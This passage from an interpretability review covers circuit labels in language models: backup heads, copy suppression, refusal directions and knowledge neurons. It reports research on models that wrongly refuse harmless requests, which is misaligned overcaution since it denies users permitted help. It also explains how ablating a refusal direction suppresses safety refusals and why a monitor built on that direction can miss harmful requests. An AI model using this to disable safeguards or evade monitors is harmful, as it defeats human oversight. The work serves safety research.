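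Some of these choices change the question, so different answers can both be right. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from known code, so its algorithm was certain. One connection in it carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, while resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation also tests how the model comes to predict a name rather than some other word, which mean ablation over similar sentences holds fixed.

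Scores have continued to depend on the ablation method. Using a slightly different formula, Zhang and colleagues gave the same 26 heads a score of 0.96 under mean ablation and 0.64 under resample ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) studied circuits in newer models for a task about documenting Python functions. When the team switched to mean ablation, one circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92, while circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored zero.

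Most of this uncertainty concerns the circuit as a whole. The claim that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy names is better supported than the claim that these 26 heads account for 87% of the behaviour, because the copy score involves no ablation.

### Backup heads and self-repair

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, heads that had contributed little before now raised the correct name's logit. They called eight of these heads backup name movers.

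Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the takeover in more detail in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their sentences, ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they ablated the name movers but held the backup heads at their usual outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backup heads' reaction repairs some of the damage. Ablating the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

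Backup heads are hard to find in an undamaged model, because one that contributes nothing yet looks the same as an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore compare the effect of ablating a head u before and after removing a set of heads S:

growth = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

Ranking heads by growth placed a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the undamaged model.

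Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in several families of models on ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so the model did better without the head.

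Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup heads. Before the model calculates logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. If a head's output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, removing the head shortens the stream, so the division leaves the other components' contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough. Self-repair also occurs in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, the practice of switching off random parts of a model during training. Dropout therefore can't fully explain self-repair, although Wang and colleagues had suggested it as the reason GPT-2 has backup heads.

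Self-repair makes a head's measured necessity depend on the method. The three name movers had large effects when path patching held the other heads fixed, but ablating all three together reduced the logit difference by only 5 to 11%. The path-patching result is better evidence of whether the label fits, while the ablation result is more useful to someone who wants to stop the model from completing these sentences, since the other heads will compensate. A small effect from ordinary ablation should count against a label only if it persists after researchers freeze or remove the likely backups.

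The eight heads labelled "backup name movers" do not all behave alike. Wang and colleagues chose them by an arbitrary threshold, and in the undamaged model only four behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the remaining two favoured "John", the wrong answer. Rushing and Nanda also saw backup heads move names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do in one task after a particular ablation, and some of them may be regular name movers elsewhere. A group label can cover similar variety in other circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports that several heads in a published group of "value fetcher heads" did not consistently match the group's description.

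### From "negative name mover" to copy suppression

Wang and colleagues called heads 10.7 and 11.10 negative name movers. Like name movers, these heads attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Their copy score, calculated with the sign reversed, was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The team guessed that the heads help the model hedge its predictions. The label was accurate on this task, but every test sentence ended just before a name, so the experiment could not show whether the effect was specific to names.

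McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They found that it lowers the logits of many kinds of words, in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that a word from the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again.
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of the predicted word.
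3. It lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for other words, such as "war".

The team named this copy suppression. It also explains why the head acted on names in the original finding. In the sentence about the store, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit.

To test the new label, the team sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. Of the sample, 80% fitted all three steps. They then examined the weights, as Wang and colleagues had done with the copy score, but for the whole vocabulary rather than just names. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token put it among the ten whose logits fell most. For 95.7%, a residual stream that predicted the token matched it more strongly than any other token. The match was much weaker when the stream contained the token as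 an input rather than as a prediction, so the head isn't simply matching repeated words.

The broader label also replaced a second narrow one, "anti-induction head", which McDougall and colleagues use for the heads with negative copying scores that Olsson and colleagues had found. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 scored highest both for anti-induction on random tokens and for suppressing names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. A researcher who studied only one of these tasks could easily have mistaken a general operation for one specific to that task.

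Copy suppression also accounts for some self-repair. Ablating the name movers makes the model predict "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution before and after the ablation and attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads. Backup heads normally attend less to a name that the name movers have copied, and attend to it more after the ablation.

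### How much of head 10.7 the new label explains

McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9% of head 10.7's effect. To calculate this, they removed everything from the head's output except what the label describes. They split the output into contributions from each earlier token, kept those from the 5% of tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. From each contribution they kept, they took only the part that lowered that token's own logit.

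Next, they measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal. They used the KL divergence, which for normal probabilities pᵢ and changed probabilities qᵢ is

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

and is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. They averaged D over ordinary text and compared it with the result of mean-ablating the head's entire direct effect on the output:

effect explained = 1 − (D with only copy suppression kept / D with the whole direct effect removed)

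The result of 0.769 means that keeping only copy suppression disturbed the predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head's direct effect. On the 1% of predictions where removing that effect did the most damage, copy suppression explained 88.1% of it.

Part of the remaining 23.1% comes from a definition that is slightly too narrow, so the figure is not the share of text on which the head does something else. If "prisons" appears in a text, the head may lower the logit of "prison" even more, but the calculation keeps only its effect on "prisons". When the attended token was one of the ten most suppressed but not the first, the most suppressed token was closely related to it 90% of the time. The head's attention also depends on information in the residual stream other than the predicted word, and the team could not identify all of it. The remainder may include a separate function too, but the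 calculation can't distinguish that from an imprecise description of this one.

The figure depends on several choices. When McDougall and colleagues used the average change in the model's loss instead of KL divergence, copy suppression explained 82%. When they used the absolute change on each prediction, so that gains and losses could not cancel out, it explained 45%. In a stricter test, they calculated the head's attention from the predicted word alone, and copy suppression explained only 25%, or 61% after adjustments such as including related words. Many other late heads also scored above 50% when the team restricted only attention or only output, but head 10.7 scored higher than any of them when the team restricted both. The paper's claim that copy suppression makes up "at least 76.9%" of the head's role is too strong, but the evidence that it is the head's main role is good.

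The new label can also be applied too broadly. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes "suppressing" heads in Pythia models that help the model give the right name by lowering the repeated name's score, whereas head 10.7 lowers the right name's score in the sentence about the store. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses "copy suppression" for a head in a small model that sorts lists. That head attends to the same tokens as a copying head and counteracts it, so its effect is similar to that of head 10.7. But the two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't be responding to the copying head's prediction, as the original label requires.

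## Refusal directions: evidence from adding and removing a direction

Most of the evidence for the label "refusal direction" comes from adding the direction to a model's activations, or removing it, and observing the replies. This is because a direction has no weights of its own to examine, unlike a name-mover head, whose weights show that it copies names. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it reduced refusal and adding it caused refusal, and they called it "necessary and sufficient" for refusing.

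"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" uses "refusal direction" as "a functional description" and says that the meaning of these directions "remains unclear". According to the paper, a direction could represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that a short phrase can describe. Other researchers have often been less careful and have used the direction to measure a model's assessment of how harmful a request is.

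### What the contrast leaves open

Arditi and colleagues found the direction by contrasting activations on harmful and harmless requests. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the two groups differ both in harmfulness and in how often the model refuses. The direction could therefore represent the harm in the request, the act of refusing, or a decision to refuse because the request is harmful.

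Adding and removing the direction cannot show whether it represents harm or refusal, because the replies would be the same either way. Removing it could lead the model to answer a harmful request either by making the model treat the request as harmless or by stopping it from refusing a request it still represents as harmful.

Requests that the model handles wrongly are more informative, because harm and refusal then come apart. The table shows how large the activation along the direction should be under each meaning:

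| Request | Harm | Refusing | Refusing because of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | High | High | High |
| Harmless, answered | Low | Low | Low |
| Harmful, answered | High | Low | Low |
| Harmless, refused | Low | High | High only if the model took it for harmful |

### Controls and representations

A direction controls a behaviour if changing the activations along it changes the behaviour. It represents a concept if the activation along it tracks the concept and the model uses that activation as information about the concept. These roles can be separate, as in a heating system where a thermometer represents the room's temperature and a radiator valve controls it.

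A direction in a language model can also distinguish two situations without controlling how the model behaves in them. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested whether a Gemma model takes different risks after realised outcomes than after paper ones. One direction distinguished the two situations, but steering with it at positive and negative strengths did not move the model's bets in opposite directions, and the median change was zero at every positive strength.

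*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) examined directions in the outputs of single attention heads for five concepts in three models. Some directions separated texts with a concept from texts without it very well, but adding them made the model express the concept less. Adding them also shifted activations in later heads as if the concept were absent. Using this shift to decide which directions to reverse improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments.

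For refusal, the evidence of control is strong. The harder question is what, if anything, the direction represents.

### Separating harm from refusal

In a chat model's prompt, a few tokens follow the user's request to mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Arditi and colleagues extracted their refusal direction from these tokens. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the request with the last token of the whole prompt, using all four kinds of request in the table.

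At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer were closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer, so those same requests were closer to harmless ones that it answered. The team therefore took a "harmfulness direction" from the end of the request. In Llama 2, this direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

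Steering with the harmfulness direction also made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore described a user's request to the model, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. A model that classifies the request as harmful should then answer "Certainly", which sounds like agreement.

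The model normally answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, the model normally answered "Certainly", and Zhao and colleagues report that adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. Instead, it seems to promote words that express refusal, whatever they mean in context.

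This also casts doubt on the word "refusal", because answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it. A reader raised this objection in a comment on a forum post about the work, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. One of the researchers replied that the name is "mainly a functional description" and that the direction may simply trigger refusal tokens. Whether models represent the idea of declining at all remained open.

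The evidence for the harmfulness direction has only partly replicated in other models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the test and found that steering with a harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that matched the vectors' lengths and used a random direction as a control. In the stricter test, steering even pushed replies towards "harmless", much like the backward directions that Torop and colleagues found.

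### Where the two directions separate

How separate the harm and refusal directions are also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They were most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. A direction taken from the middle of this model could therefore mix harm with refusal even if it comes from the right token. *HARC* found a similar structure in five model families.

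*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a related division in a multilingual model, between detecting harm and refusing. Harm was readable in the middle layers, along nearly the same direction in English and several Indian languages (cosines of 0.90 to 0.95). The large change in activations that accompanied refusal occurred in late layers, along a different direction. This could explain how the model detected harm about equally well in each language but refused unevenly.

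One result fits the label less well. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) examined a direction from layer 11 of a chat model. The direction was consistent across tasks for harmful requests, but activations along it were similar for harmless requests the model wrongly refused and requests it answered. By the table above, that direction tracks harm, or refusing because of harm, but not refusing in general. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite for wrongly refused requests at the end of the prompt. The choice of layer may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and requests. Two teams can therefore use similar methods and give the name "refusal direction" to vectors that represent different things.

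### Harm, moral judgement and refusal

A model might also refuse because of a moral judgement broader than harm. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction with a direction for judging actions right or wrong. Both came from the token just before the reply, where activations vary mainly along 8 to 15 dimensions. Even unrelated directions overlap a good deal in so few dimensions, so Reblitz-Richardson compared each cosine similarity with those of random directions that vary in the same way as the activations.

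It then tested what affects refusal by patching activations between similar requests that call for opposite judgements. The patch was either complete or limited to a set of directions, and the result was

share = change along the refusal direction with the limited patch / change with the complete patch

The same calculation works for the judgement direction. The limited patches contained either a single direction for harm or up to 16 directions for moral content.

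| Model | Cosine, refusal and judgement | 95th percentile, random directions | Refusal share, moral directions | Refusal share, harm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

In OLMo, going from 1 to 16 moral directions raised the share for judgement from 0.05 to 0.66, while the share for refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm and only slightly on the model's other moral knowledge. This is plausible but not settled, because the test used 42 pairs of requests and a confidence interval for the difference between refusal and judgement included zero. The test also measured activations rather than replies, and in a related test OLMo refused only about 17% of even the most harmful requests.

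In Llama, by contrast, the moral directions accounted for about as much of the effect on refusal (0.85) as on judgement (0.79), and clearly more than harm alone. Removing the refusal direction also lowered Llama's accuracy at moral judgement from 75% to 60%, and OLMo's from 75% to 73%. The result for Qwen was unclear. For a fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, the study has only correlations, which suggest that refusal depends mainly on harm.

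Llama has the lowest cosine in the table but the strongest causal link between refusal and moral judgement. Small cosines are therefore poor evidence that two functions are separate. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low values for OLMo and Llama as active separation, but random directions in such a narrow space would often produce values this small. The safer conclusion is that the study detected no overlap.

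Large cosines can also mislead. In GPT-OSS, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine of 0.977 when both were taken from the end of the request. Reblitz-Richardson discounts this figure because the two directions came from overlapping sets of requests, the same confound as in the original contrast. When the refusal direction was taken from a later token, its cosine with the harm direction was 0.16.

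OLMo's developers also released versions of the model from earlier in training, so we can check where the refusal direction came from. Applying the same contrast to the model before chat training gave a direction whose cosine similarity to the later one was only 0.155. Chat training therefore seems to have built most of the refusal direction. Because chat training teaches models to refuse, this is some evidence that refusal is the direction's function in the selection sense as well as the causal sense.

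### Whether there is a single direction

The title of the 2024 paper also calls the direction "single". A direction can be necessary and sufficient for refusal without being the only one that controls it. Similarly, a lamp needs both its switch on and its plug in, so someone can turn it off using either one.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. For N vectors b₁ to b_N at right angles to each other, it contains every combination

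r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and at least one above 0

Cones of up to five dimensions were found in all the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Control over refusal became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, particularly in smaller models.

Directions at right angles can still affect each other. Removing one leaves the activation along the other unchanged at that point, but later layers are nonlinear and can carry the effect across. The team saw this happen in both directions between the original refusal direction and a new one at right angles to it. They therefore defined a stricter condition. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer,

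cos(x, u) = cos(x without v, u) and cos(x, v) = cos(x without u, v)

where x is the normal activation and "x without v" is the activation when v has been absent from all layers so far. The team found several directions that approximately met this condition and still affected refusal more than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that they do not all do the same job.

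These directions may not be separate mechanisms, however. As Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge, they optimised all of them towards the same target replies. The directions could therefore all act through one later mechanism. An optimiser can also find directions that affect refusal when a researcher intervenes on them but that the model seldom uses otherwise. The team showed that specially designed inputs could change the activation along one of the new directions, but ordinary requests may not.

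### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons that have little to do with harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned safety, such as hate speech, while others involved incomplete questions, tasks the model cannot do, or questions that treat it as a person.

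In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Joad and colleagues describe this as one shared "control knob". The directions differed more in the style of the refusals they produced. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it is not human, and the one from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

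At the strengths used in the team's main results, models refused at least 90% of both harmful and harmless requests in 30 of the 33 combinations of model and direction. Differences between directions are hard to detect when a model refuses nearly everything, but the team reports a similar pattern at lower strengths, which makes the finding more convincing. The one clear exception was in Qwen-7B, where the direction from incomplete questions left both refusal rates close to their starting point of 50%.

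The directions' effects differed more when they were removed than when they were added. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the non-safety groups. A direction computed from one kind of refusal generally transferred poorly to other kinds, while one computed from all 11 kinds together had a broad effect.

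A simplified example shows how refusal directions can be interchangeable when added but not when removed. Suppose two refusal directions are r₁ = c + s₁ and r₂ = c + s₂, where c is shared, s₁ and s₂ are each specific to one direction, and all three have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The cosine of r₁ and r₂ is then 0.5, in the middle of the range the team found. Adding either direction adds all of c, so both can cause refusal. But removing r₁ from an activation equal to r₂ takes away only half of c and leaves s₂ in place, which may be enough for the model to still refuse.

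The team's analysis of sparse autoencoder latents supports this interpretation. A small core of latents was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger number were specific to one or a few. Steering with ten of the refusal latents in a group reproduced the general increase in refusal, whereas steering with random latents had much weaker effects.

### How many dimensions refusal needs

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions a researcher needs in order to control refusal reliably. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number t for which

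- control does not get worse as the number of directions grows towards t, and
- more than t directions add little or nothing.

Both conditions must hold for causing the behaviour by addition and for suppressing it by removal, and the replies have to stay coherent.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one dimension was enough for refusals that come from safety training. Different calculation methods gave different directions that worked about equally well. These results are compatible with the concept cones, because more than one direction can be enough on its own.

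For the second kind of refusal in the study, the model received a harmless question, such as one about nuclear fission and fusion, with an instruction to refuse all requests. Even five directions calculated for this kind of refusal did not control it reliably. Removing them had little effect in Llama and damaged the replies in Qwen. Removing the directions for safety refusals did little to stop the models from refusing on instruction.

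The failure with five directions may be partly due to how the team found them. They took the safety directions from requests but the others from questions followed by complete replies, so the second set may capture the wording of a finished refusal better than what led to it. This does not affect the other result, that directions which control safety refusals barely affect refusals made on instruction. That result comes from only two fairly small models, but it agrees with what Joad and colleagues found for incomplete and impossible requests.

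### What the name supports

"Refusal direction" is a good label for a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. The evidence covers many open models, and several teams have reproduced the basic effect. Judging how specific that control is requires comparing the direction with random directions and measuring its effects on other tasks.

The word "the" in "the refusal direction" is harder to defend, because other directions also control safety refusals and models can still decline for other reasons after this one is removed. "A safety-refusal direction" would be more accurate.

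A model can represent a request as harmful and still have a low activation along the refusal direction. The "refusal" label therefore does not justify treating the direction as the model's representation of harm, although the two overlap in some models and layers. A safety monitor that relied on this direction could miss a harmful request even when the model represents it as harmful.

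## Testing specificity with matched controls and other tasks

Testing only mathematics could lead a researcher to mislabel attention head 29 in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B as a mathematics head. When Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) set its output to zero in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, the model's accuracy fell by 81 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks, but also by 63 points on programming problems and 38 points on general benchmarks. The damaged model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and it answered every problem on one programming benchmark with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime.

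The head therefore does something many tasks require, and Bair and colleagues call it a universal head. Comparing it with random heads on mathematics alone would not have shown this, which is why the specificity formula also includes other tasks.

### Double dissociation

Even a high specificity score can be misleading, because some tasks are easier to disrupt than others. Suppose ablating a head halves a model's accuracy at long division but barely affects its spelling. The head may be specifically involved in division, or division may just be the first ability to fail when any part of the model is damaged.

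Neuroscientists have the same problem when they study brain damage, so they look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs ability A but not B, while damage to another part impairs B but not A. For example, some patients with damage deep in the temporal lobes can repeat a list of digits but can't form lasting memories of new events. On that evidence alone, lasting memory might simply be more fragile than the ability to repeat digits. But some patients with damage elsewhere in the left hemisphere can repeat only one or two digits and still remember new events well. Fragility can't explain both cases, so the two abilities probably depend at least partly on different parts of the brain.

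Researchers would need to find a second head in the language model whose removal hurts spelling but not division. Even that would only show that the two tasks depend on different heads. The "division head" might still be used for all arithmetic, or for every task that involves digits.

### Comparison with random circuits

For a whole circuit, the simplest comparison is with random circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied five tests to six circuits. Two of these are in transformers compiled from known programs. Researchers discovered the other four in trained models, and they include a circuit for induction and the name-mover circuit in GPT-2 small. Three of the tests are strict:

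- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest of the model is statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a random connection that the researchers have just added to it.

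| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Completing Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Name-mover circuit | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Choosing a later year | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The induction circuit did best of the four discovered circuits, but it comes from a very small model, where circuits are easier to isolate. The name-mover circuit failed the minimality test because about 20% of its connections could be removed with little effect on how closely it matched the model.

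The other two tests compare each circuit with 100 random ones. The name-mover circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The induction circuit did better than random circuits containing 30%. Removing either circuit also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. Both circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, though neither is an exact account of the task.

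However, the damage from removal was an unreliable measure. When the team replaced activations with those from altered prompts, removing the name-mover circuit changed the model's behaviour more than removing every connection did. This did not happen with zero ablation.

None of the five tests involves a second task, so a circuit made of universal heads could beat every random circuit, and might even pass the strict tests, without doing anything specific to the task it is named after.

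### Comparison with other tasks' circuits

Li and Subramani made the missing comparison on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the sentences about Mary and John, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, the team scored every component and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples. They then removed this circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a matched control, they removed a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks.

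The scores came from two automated methods that estimate the effect of patching each component without running the model separately for each one. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a component's activation between two prompts by how sensitive the output is to that activation. RelP replaces this sensitivity with the component's share of the credit for the output, which it calculates by passing credit back through the model layer by layer.

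To measure specificity, Li and Subramani calculated

specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed − average accuracy lost on that task when another task's circuit is removed

This comparison is between different circuits on the same task, whereas the specificity formula compares one component's effects across tasks. Performance on a fragile task will drop under every ablation, so the task's fragility largely cancels out of the gap. Large gaps on all six tasks would therefore follow the pattern of a double dissociation.

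The table also gives the median reuse. For a single example, reuse is the share of the important components that belong to the task's circuit.

| Units in the circuit | Discovery method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

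Removing the circuit of heads and MLP blocks found for one task hurt the other tasks, on average, almost as much as removing their own circuits. By the usual standards, a paper could still have called one of these circuits "the addition circuit". The circuits recurred reliably across examples, and on every task except Boolean logic, removing them did clearly more damage than removing the matched control.

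The main reason is that the circuits share MLP blocks. For EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where overlap is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, which is the same for every prompt.

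Such overlap was hard to avoid in the Gemma models because of the choice of units. More than 90% of the components in their EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with 10% of the model's components has 23 components, so two circuits of that size would have to share most of their MLP blocks. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would also probably disable it for any task. The 0.7-point gap is therefore good evidence against giving these circuits task-specific names, but weaker evidence that the models lack task-specific parts, which could be smaller than a block.

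The neuron results support this interpretation. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons, except for the sentences about Mary and John, where removing the circuit had no effect. But the neurons in a task's circuit made up only about 4% of those that mattered for a typical example. Although they affect the task specifically, identifying them does not explain how the model performs it. Sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B gave similar results, so switching from neurons to latents did not solve the problem.

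Li and Subramani also removed the components that belong to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this hurt performance on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself. The exception was addition, where removing the components exclusive to its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

Changing the discovery method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. If researchers label a component because it belongs to a task's circuit, they should at least check that a second method also includes it.

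### Heads that do seem specific

Bair and colleagues found much more specific components by looking only at attention heads. They zero-ablated a hundred or more random sets of heads and measured accuracy each time. They fitted a regression that treats the drop in accuracy from ablating a set as the sum of the drops from its heads, and assumes that most heads contribute nothing. They took the five heads with the largest estimated drops as candidates. Adding up effects ignores interactions such as self-repair, so the method may miss heads with backups, but it needs far fewer runs than testing every head individually.

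Removing the five heads chosen on school mathematics problems lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on such problems by 60.5 points, but lowered its average on four general benchmarks by only 1 point. In Llama-3.1-8B, the drops were 40.6 points and 1 point. Removing the Llama heads also lowered the score on a separate arithmetic benchmark by 60.2 points. Two of these heads accounted for most of that drop, and earlier research found that one attends to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. "Arithmetic head" is a fairly well-supported name for these two, because it fits both the effect of removing them and where they attend. The evidence for programming heads in the same model is weaker, because removing them caused a drop of only 11.7 points.

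This study conflicts less with Li and Subramani's than it seems to. Bair and colleagues left all MLP blocks in place, removed five heads rather than a tenth of the model, and filtered out universal heads before judging specificity. Both studies also found components specialised for arithmetic. Together they suggest that some heads are specific to a task, although most of the components a task needs are shared with other tasks.

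Bair and colleagues also report a case in which the label depends on the choice of comparison tasks. In two small Llama models, they looked for heads that performance on WMDP depends on. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing a single head lowered the score to about 25%, the level of guessing, and left three general benchmarks unaffected. But the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of ordinary academic knowledge, also fell to the level of guessing, so the team describes these as heads for multiple-choice questions about knowledge. Without the MMLU result, a researcher might have labeled one a "hazardous-knowledge head". A safety team that removed it to make a model less dangerous might only have made the model worse at answering multiple-choice questions.

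### Knowledge neurons

The label "knowledge neuron" rests on a method for finding the neurons behind a single fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron in the MLP blocks, they calculated

score = w · ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where w is the neuron's normal activation, P(v) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is v, and P′ is the rate at which this probability changes with v. The calculation adds up the changes in probability as the neuron goes from zero to its normal value.

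A neuron could score highly because it promotes a word for grammatical reasons. To exclude such neurons, the team worded each fact in several ways and kept only neurons that scored highly on most versions. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the last layers. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. As a control, the team zeroed a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation, which lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

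The result for setting neurons to zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team selected neurons for nearly the same effect that the experiment measured. Only one neuron changes in the formula, so the integral simplifies to P(w) − P(0), the probability lost when that neuron is set to zero. The control was also weak, because many of its neurons were highly active regardless of the fact. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared about two of their four control neurons.

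Other evidence depends less on how the neurons were selected. The knowledge neurons were much more active on web sentences that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin than on sentences that mentioned only Ireland, even though the team had hidden the word "Dublin". Facts about different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons, but facts about the same relation shared 1.2 of about four on average, so some of these neurons may respond to "capital of" rather than to Ireland's capital. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a particular relation in newer models and found that some were strongly associated with several relations.

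The most direct challenge to the name "knowledge neuron" came from applying the same method to grammar. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used sentences in which BERT has to choose between words like "that" and "those" to match a noun. The method picked out one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Setting these neurons to zero changed the probabilities of such words. By the original criteria, grammatical number is as easy to locate in the model as a fact like the capital of Ireland, and the requirement that neurons score highly on many sentences doesn't exclude the grammatical ones.

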